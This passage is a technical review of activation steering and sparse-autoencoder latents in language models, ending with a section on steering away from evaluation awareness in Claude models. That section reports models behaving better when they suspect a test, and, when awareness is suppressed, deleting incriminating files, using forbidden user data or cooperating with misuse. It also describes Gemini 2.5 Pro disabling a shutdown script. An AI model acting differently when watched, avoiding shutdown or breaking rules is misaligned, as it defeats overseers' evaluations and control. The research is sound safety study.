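Suppose "party" is twice as likely in texts about weddings as elsewhere, "bride" is four times as likely, and all other tokens are equally likely in both. Their starting probabilities in some context are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. A coefficient of $\alpha$ multiplies the first by $2^\alpha$ and the second by $4^\alpha$, after which the total is scaled back to 1:

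| Coefficient | "party" | "bride" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | less than 0.01 |

Using a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as the steering coefficient increases. For example, "party" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "bride" overtakes it. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier, which leaves a range of coefficients where the concept is strong but several words remain likely. The peaks depend on the context, so a coefficient that works for one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions, although the simplified model treats concepts as sets of tokens, which real concepts aren't.

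In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues' *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the unit is a concept such as a persona. They describe the model as having a degree of belief in the concept, which examples in the prompt and steering both change:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \text{prior log-odds} + \text{evidence from the prompt} + k\alpha$$

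where $k$ is a constant for the vector. The examples supply evidence for the concept, and steering shifts the prior. If the odds start at 1 to 100 and each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by ten, the probability of the behaviour goes from 1% to 9%, 50% and 91%. A small increase can therefore have little effect at first and a dramatic one later. It also follows that a steered model should need fewer examples to adopt a persona. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Their formula's predictions for steering strengths it hadn't been fitted to had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

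That is strong evidence for the shape of the effect, but it doesn't establish that the vector represents the persona. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some vectors favour whichever answer is already more probable. In experiments with a small Gemma 3 model on multiple-choice questions about bias and safety, a vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was more probable before steering, even when it was wrong. Reversing which answers were more probable in the examples used to build the vector, while still subtracting wrong from correct, produced a vector that pointed almost the opposite way.

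Sadeghi and Becker's tests on factual questions suggest that the effect of steering depends on both the direction and the model's initial certainty. They steered models towards "unknown", using the difference between questions the models couldn't answer and questions they could. For wrong answers that a model rarely repeated in further attempts, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. For wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Random directions with the same side effect also changed the uncertain answers, but by 1 to 9 points.

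## Do sparse autoencoder features steer as well as other directions?

Clamping a latent amounts to adding its decoder direction, so a dictionary with 16,000 latents provides 16,000 steering vectors. Their main appeal is that they can be obtained without collecting examples of a concept. For some time there was little evidence on how well they worked, because steering studies tended to compare a few methods on a few behaviours.

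### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare many methods, including prompting and finetuning, on many concepts. They took the concepts from labels that language models had written for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept that usually has nothing to do with them. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. If these scores are $c$, $i$ and $f$, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

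$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen later published some answers that illustrate the scoring. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. This answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0.

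AxBench also has a detection test, in which each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept use a related word in a different sense. These are the average scores over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
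| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

LoReFT is a finetuning method that learns small changes to the activations instead of the weights. For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present.

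Prompting beat every steering method, and on average it beat finetuning too. Its lead over steering was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while ReFT-r1, the best steering method, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that steering catches up as models get better at following instructions.

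The difference of means did better than latents, but both did badly. The lowest score an answer can get above 0 is 1, which takes three scores of 1. Latents averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of the answers steered with them scored 0, as did at least 76% of those steered with the difference of means.

Latents also did poorly at detection when Wu and colleagues chose them by their labels. These latents scored 0.695, even though most of the texts must be fairly easy to tell apart, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Choosing the latent that best separated the labelled training examples raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe shows a clearer mismatch between detection and steering, with nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for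 detecting a concept differ from the best directions for steering towards it.

The supervised steering vector came last at steering, which is more surprising because its training directly maximises the probability of the wanted text. It may have done poorly partly because training uses a single strength, while the test applies the vector at many others.

Wu and colleagues attribute the latents' low scores partly to their labels. An automatic process produced the labels, and it tends to pick out particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so some latents may have failed because they represented something other than their label. For the smaller model, the dictionaries also came from the base version of Gemma, while the test used the chat version. Using addition instead of clamping doesn't explain the low scores, because clamping did worse, at 0.088.

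### Choosing latents by their effect

A latent's label usually describes the texts that activate it, which may reveal little about how the latent affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent one score for the texts that activate it and another for its effect on the output. Both scores use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to a vector from an earlier layer. Applying it to a latent's decoder direction gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most.

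The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the phrase "In my experience," while adding the latent at a high strength. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the value without steering. If steering lifts a listed token from almost nothing to the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8, the latent scores about 0.8.

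One of their layer 8 latents fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Adding it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a story beginning "She saw a", and adding it at high strength made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 latent for hair has an output score of 0.81. Adding it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

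Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of both Gemma models. Latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and few had both. The "primary" latent does affect the output, but through a word that isn't on its list. An early latent could in principle steer well and still get a low output score, because many later layers process its effect before it reaches the output.

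Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model, leaving out latents with low output scores. With the strictest threshold, 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares the filtered latents with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published, 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered latents, the filtered latents scored about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31.

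Part of the remaining difference comes from the scoring. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's concept, relevance and fluency scores and then averages across answers, whereas Arad and colleagues average each score across answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the other two, and another gets 0 for fluency and 2 for the other two. AxBench gives both answers 0. Arad and colleagues' method averages the scores to 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.2 overall. Averaging first can raise the overall score but never lower it. The judge and the instructions also differed, so it isn't safe to conclude from 0.546 that latents had almost caught up with LoRA's 0.602 at the same layer.

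The filter also removes concepts from the test. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60% of latents. This may not matter to someone who can choose among many topics, but a user who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't drop it just because its latent has a low score. The published scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1, by contrast, cover all 500 concepts.

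### Concepts that a latent already matches

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to AxBench replaces the automatic labels with tags people gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They kept tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, discarded latents with an output score below 0.001, and tested the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

At layers 17 and 32 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the latents from several forums scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6), though prompting still did better. The researchers also tested 100 random latents with their original labels and got roughly the low scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, so different software or a more lenient judge doesn't explain the improvement. Selected latents still steered better than random ones when both had their original labels, so the choice of latent matters as well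 as the wording of its label.

They tuned the selection by hand, which could have overfitted it to the test. To guard against this, they tuned it only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums.

But the concepts were easier than AxBench's. Working "baseball" or "dinosaur" into an answer is simpler than working in "technical terms and parameters related to errors and status in programming contexts", a label from AxBench's larger collection. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's. LoRA probably would have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it on the new concepts. They compared the latents with LoRA's published score on the old ones.

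They argue that simpler labels can't be the whole explanation. If the new labels were only easier for the judge to understand, scores for both prompting and latents should have risen. Instead, latents nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept.

This fairly answers the worry about wording, but the selection favours latents in another way. A tag enters the test only if some latent already matches it, whereas prompting and LoRA would also work on tags with no matching latent. The result is good evidence that a dictionary has useful steering directions for many everyday topics, but it doesn't show how often a dictionary would have one for a topic chosen without reference to its latents. AxBench comes closer to testing that, despite the faults in its labels.

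Wu and colleagues write that they chose AxBench's steering factor "independently for every concept", which contradicts another suggestion by Jørgensen and Hansen, that AxBench handicapped latents by using the same steering coefficient for all of them. The two studies differ instead in how much data they used to choose the factor. Wu and colleagues had only five answers for each factor, while Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at every strength and repeatedly split them into groups for choosing and testing. When most answers score 0, five are often too few to show which factor is best. This may have lowered the latents' scores somewhat in AxBench, but the other steering methods had the same difficulty.

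The judge also makes mistakes. When steered with a latent for Spain, the model wrote a comment in Spanish inside some code, and the judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish students rate some answers, and the students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge. The trial was small and gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

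They also tried Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of published dictionaries and failed to steer it well. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so both replies to AxBench rely on a single family of models and its dictionaries.

### Do interpretable latents steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents get better steering scores, as they would be expected to if a clear label were a good sign that a latent will steer well. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well latents' descriptions predicted which texts activate them, and steering by AxBench's method with 100 concepts per autoencoder.

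The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.30. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. At 0.30, the more interpretable autoencoder in a randomly chosen pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token (L0), and disappeared in those with more than 500.

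These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within a dictionary are better for steering. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work on individual latents that found a weak negative relationship between how well a description fits a latent and the latent's effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select latents without labels or lists of tokens. They amplify one latent and measure the change in

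$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most likely next tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. They prefer latents that change this number a lot in either direction. In other words, they look for latents that have a large effect on the model's predictions, whatever that effect is.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
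| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, all below the 52.52% average reported in the abstract. Its results may also be inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best. Still, both selection methods at least roughly double the scores obtained without selection, and selection helps on Qwen as well as Gemma.

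Wang and colleagues' second correlation, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score from selecting latents, so it shows only that more interpretable autoencoders don't gain more from selection. They interpret the drop from the first correlation to mean that interpretability becomes irrelevant, or even harmful, among the best steering latents. But percentage improvement doesn't measure how well an autoencoder steers after selection. An autoencoder that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by only 100% and still steers much better.

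### When the label and the effect differ

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with the latent at one strength and seeing whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a label can pass this check at one strength and fail at another.

They studied a latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Its label was "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added the latent's direction at several strengths:

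| Steering coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The number of disclaimers fell by more than half at a coefficient of 500, although the latent's label suggests that adding more of it should not reduce them. The model also began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

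A similar latent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gives a cleaner example. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted its direction, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the latent's label. But the share in which the model wrote as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which there was no reason to expect from the label. The text remained as varied as before.

It isn't clear how common such cases are. Another Qwen latent, for humans making art, behaved more or less as expected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no further coherent switches when they screened the 50 latents most closely associated with the model's introspective style, though they attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the strengths where its style begins to change. The dictionaries for both models also came from their base versions, which may have made the labels less accurate for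 the chat versions.

Labels for individual latents can also fail to describe what several latents do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer latent and two others, one labelled philosophy of mind and the other wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a coefficient of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were suppressed, 4 of 12 tomato soup recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Random directions that disturbed the activations by about the same amount produced this result in only 2 of 400 recipes. Five other trios of latents never produced the codes, although they damaged the text in other ways. The sample is small, but none of the three labels suggests an effect on recipes.

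### Taking steering vectors apart

A sparse autoencoder might help explain why other steering vectors work, even if its individual latents are mediocre steering vectors. A difference of means often contains more than the intended concept, and the autoencoder could in principle split it into labelled parts. Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, tried this on two of Turner and colleagues' steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. They judged each vector by how often the steered model used words related to the concept and by how much the vector harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

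The first vector was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the most active latent was clearly about anger, although it made up only 16% of the total latent activity. Adding this latent alone produced more angry text than adding the original vector did, for the same amount of harm.

The second vector came from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Its largest latents included two for weddings, but also some for the words "talk" and "about", for plurals, and for the spaces added to make the two prompts equally long. Nearly all were easy to interpret. But the vector Conmy and Nanda built from hand-picked interpretable latents was much worse than the original.

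They then passed both prompts through the autoencoder and subtracted one full reconstruction from the other. This vector was somewhat worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at very low and very high ones, so the reconstructions had kept most of the information needed for steering. The hand-picked set had left out latents that fired on the negative prompt. Adding the top three to five of these drastically improved the vector, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

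The sparse autoencoder was more useful for removing unwanted parts of the steering vector than for replacing it. The original vector steered better after Conmy and Nanda removed the directions of two latents for spaces. Removing them doesn't require a good reconstruction, because everything the autoencoder fails to represent stays in the vector.

A more direct approach is to feed the steering vector into the autoencoder and see which latents are active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why this gives misleading results in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used a corrigibility vector for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, made from 340 pairs of prompts. Corrigibility is a model's willingness to let people correct it.

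The latent that responded most strongly to the corrigibility steering vector had a value of 95. But it had a value of 89 for a vector of all zeros, and most of the other top latents were the same for both vectors. The decomposition came mainly from the encoder's biases and had little to do with corrigibility.

This happens because activations have a component that is present whatever the text. For the latent in question, the encoder's output for an ordinary activation is strongly negative before the bias is added, and a bias of about 86 brings it to around zero. Suppose the outputs before the bias are −80 for a prompt with the behaviour and −86 for one without it. Adding the bias gives the latent a value of 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so its true contribution to the difference is 6. If the activations are subtracted first, the constant component cancels and the output before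 the bias is 6. The encoder still adds 86, so the latent appears to have a value of 92. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because the constant component is still missing.

The other problem is that a latent can't have a negative value. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. The steering vector should therefore contain negative amounts of them, but the autoencoder sets them to zero. It can also activate a latent that neither kind of prompt involves. Mayne and colleagues found two latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82. If the directions have length one, subtracting 2 units of the first adds 1.64 units along the second, so the second may fire.

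The missing negative values also fit Conmy and Nanda's results with their wedding vector, where latents from the negative prompt were essential. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two prompts separately and then subtracting the latents' values, which avoids both problems. Conmy and Nanda did something similar when they subtracted full reconstructions. The resulting vector was still worse than the original at medium strengths, so encoding the prompts separately probably doesn't remove the effect of what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

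### Combining latents with labelled examples

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) use the same idea to produce new steering vectors. They encode examples with and without a behaviour and keep the latents that best distinguish the two groups. They then multiply each latent's decoder direction by its average value and subtract the total for the latents that favour the unwanted behaviour. The result is like a difference of means restricted to the selected latents.

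They compared four existing rules for choosing the latents. These use the difference in a latent's average value, the difference in how often it fires, both of these together, or a measure of how much the latent reveals about the model's behaviour. The tasks were to influence how the model handles conflicts between the prompt and its own knowledge, to change the sentiment of its text, and to make it less toxic. The table gives success rates in percent, with the range over the four rules:

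| Task | Llama 2 7B, difference of means | Llama 2 7B, sets of latents | Gemma 2 2B, difference of means | Gemma 2 2B, sets of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Toxicity | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |

In five of the six comparisons, every rule beat the difference of means, and in the sixth the rules were only slightly behind. This is a better result for dictionaries than AxBench's, where the difference of means beat single latents. The two results come from different tasks and different numbers of latents, and a broad behaviour such as toxicity may need many latents where a narrow topic needs one.

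The rules for choosing latents are still crude. Liu and colleagues tried sets of 100 to 1,500 latents and found that, after a point, adding more didn't help and sometimes hurt. When they replaced the lower-ranked half of a set of 100 with randomly chosen latents of similar rank, some of the new sets did better than the original.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. Some of the latents that share a concept rank highly and others don't, even though they steer in nearly the same direction. They therefore select the top-ranked latents along with their closest neighbours, giving less similar neighbours less weight. This improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and rule, by at most 4.5 percentage points and sometimes by almost nothing.

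These vectors depend on labelled examples, so they lose the main advantage of using a dictionary. They also haven't been compared with prompting, which AxBench suggests would be a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues mention a practical coding task on which dictionaries did well. In a 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and got the best available tradeoff between control and preserving the model's other abilities.

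Avoiding labelled examples may not save much when the researcher can name the concept. In AxBench, a language model wrote the examples, and the training data for a ReFT-r1 vector cost less than one US cent per concept. Wu and colleagues used this method to make ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts, roughly the size of a small sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They also trained a model to produce a vector directly from the description of a concept it had not seen. On the two layers they tested, the vectors this model produced scored 0.415 and 0.466, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors trained on examples and less than 0.2 for latents.

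Neurons are another alternative to latents. They require neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary, and in Shone and Dunlap's tests they steered about as well as trained methods. The model writes along a neuron's output vector in ordinary use, but researchers don't know whether it also writes along a latent's decoder direction. Finding the right neuron is still a problem, because the texts that activate a neuron can be as misleading as those that activate a latent. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their outputs, which is much the same remedy that Arad and colleagues propose for latents.

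## What has steering done for the study of model safety?

AxBench measured how well a method can work a chosen topic into an answer, and prompting usually does that best. Prompting is less suited to a problem Anthropic had in 2025, when its models had become good at recognising safety tests. If a model has detected signs that a scenario is invented, saying in the prompt that it is real may have little effect. Steering can directly change the model's representation of the test.

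### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it on 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented situations that give a model an opportunity to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model never took a misaligned action, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took one on about 11% of the prompts. But Sonnet 4.5's responses also included remarks that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time, which made its perfect score hard to interpret.

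The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this awareness, ten of them from a sparse autoencoder they trained on the middle layer of an intermediate version of the model. They compared an early version of the model with the final one to see which latents had become more active on the tests. Latents for fake or fictional content accounted for several of the ten largest increases. On the honeypots, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing can't explain the rise. They chose four latents from this comparison, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking for latents that were active when the model mentioned a test.

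The other four directions came from pairs of short prompts. For one, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". The other pairs contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one, a test with a conversation, and a test with an almost empty prompt.

They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. Every direction made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. Some directions also led to misaligned actions, though how many depended heavily on the test:

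| Test | Mentioned testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Strong steering in any direction can damage a model's judgement, so the researchers also tried steering with ten random latents on the honeypots. These reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen latents did and produced no misaligned actions. The random latents are a good control for the chosen latents because they had the same length. They are a looser control for the vectors from prompt pairs because those vectors kept their original, varying lengths.

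In one honeypot scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without steering, the model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "test versus conversation" direction, it deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model also didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

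The researchers repeated the experiment with automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and plays it out over several turns. Steering with either the "fake or suspicious content" latent or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour. With the latent suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. None of the directions made it behave worse than Sonnet 4.

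### What the experiment established

The steering let researchers control how often the model talked about testing, and showed that part of the model's good behaviour depended on representations related to tests. To see whether the same latents mattered without steering, Anthropic examined 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activity predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. So these latents probably play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

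A direction might also combine "this is a test" with "behave ethically", and suppressing it would then make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. That is some reassurance, but steering vectors often contain more than researchers intended, so it doesn't rule the problem out.

Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would have done if the same situations had been real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a way to test steering on models whose deployment behaviour is known. Hua's group trained models to behave one way in evaluations and another in deployment, then steered them on prompts that would normally trigger the evaluation behaviour. The models switched to their deployment behaviour, which shows that steering can recover a model's behaviour outside tests, at least when researchers have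 deliberately trained in the difference.

The system card doesn't compare steering with a prompt that tells the model the scenario is real, which would have been a cheap and useful baseline. It does compare the final model with an earlier model in a way that requires no steering. The researchers took the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerated the difference:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

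If a token has a score of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, then with $\alpha = 1$ its amplified score is 3. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made the model identify scenarios as tests more often, and sometimes earlier in the response. This supports the finding that awareness of being tested had grown, but it can't show how the model behaves when that awareness is low.

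Finetuning the model to ignore signs of a test might also make it less aware of being tested, but the researchers would then be testing different weights from the ones they planned to release. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, which is an advantage in an audit.

### How the method fared on later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. Hua reports that steering again reduced mentions of testing but this time had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, but it left these out of Opus 4.5's training and instead trained the model to think more carefully about the consequences of its answers. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Hua tentatively suggests that it relied less on thoughts about testing as a cue to behave well.

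If so, a change in training reduced the dependence that steering had exposed in Sonnet 4.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. The steering may also have been too weak. Hua points out that Anthropic steered at only one layer, and would have preferred steering that brought mentions of testing closer to zero. Another commenter replied that this could backfire, because the steering might make the model talk less about tests without removing its awareness of them.

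The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 gave some support to that worry. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that steering made the model say less about being tested but often had little effect on awareness it didn't express. Suppressing the directions made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be easier to misuse in real conditions than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would also protect it in real use. The two explanations have opposite implications for safety, and steering alone doesn't show which is correct.

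In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suppressed three vectors made from contrasting prompts, the same ones it had used on Claude Mythos Preview. Deception and important omissions increased slightly more than in earlier models, but the increase was still modest.

Researchers also began to rely more on descriptions from natural language autoencoders to detect awareness in a model's activations. hugobowne notes in *White-Box Interpretability* that such descriptions indicated unspoken awareness in about 6.5% of audit turns for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used vectors from contrasting prompts to measure how strongly the model represented being tested or monitored.

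Newer models still show awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Alignment assessments now regularly include analyses of model internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes them in its discussion of how far the alignment assessment can be trusted.

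Steering can also test whether a description of an activation is right. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The experiment was designed to help understand the model's plan, which asking it in the prompt to rhyme with "mouse" would not have revealed.

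### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the Sonnet 4.5 case to explain why the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), stresses that the successful method simply subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, and did not need the years of work on more ambitious methods.

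The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns this into a procedure. Researchers first choose a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. Since they can't yet study the future models they are worried about, they pick a measurable proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complex only if these fail.

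The team measures because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, its researchers tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They believe they learned far more once they tested autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

Steering isn't always the simplest method. In another of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Prompting both explained and fixed the behaviour, so they had no reason to look at activations.

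The Sonnet 4.5 case supports the general advice better than it supports the comparison with sparse autoencoders. The essay calls a vector from a single pair of prompts the best method. The system card gives a range of results for the 14 directions, but its text doesn't identify which did best on the honeypots. The highest rate there was eight or nine prompts out of 100, so small differences between directions could easily be chance. The vectors also differed in strength. In the longer audits, a latent was one of the two directions that stood out. Overall, the latents had no clear advantage, and writing a pair of prompts takes much less work than training an autoencoder. The autoencoder did help the researchers see how the model's representations had changed during training, which a pair of prompts chosen in advance would have been less likely to reveal.

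The essay also makes the case sound more settled than the system card does. It describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, and says that interpretability researchers fixed the broken evaluation. Anthropic concludes only that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and notes that this doesn't require strategic deception, because noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the steering vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, but calls this doubtful.

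Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began this work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, so it is an odd example to use in arguing for starting with a measurable task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. The rate of misalignment would also have been a bad target, because researchers who tried to maximise it could simply have made the model worse. They could safely optimise the suppression of the model's awareness of being tested, but several vectors that suppressed it had no effect on blackmail.

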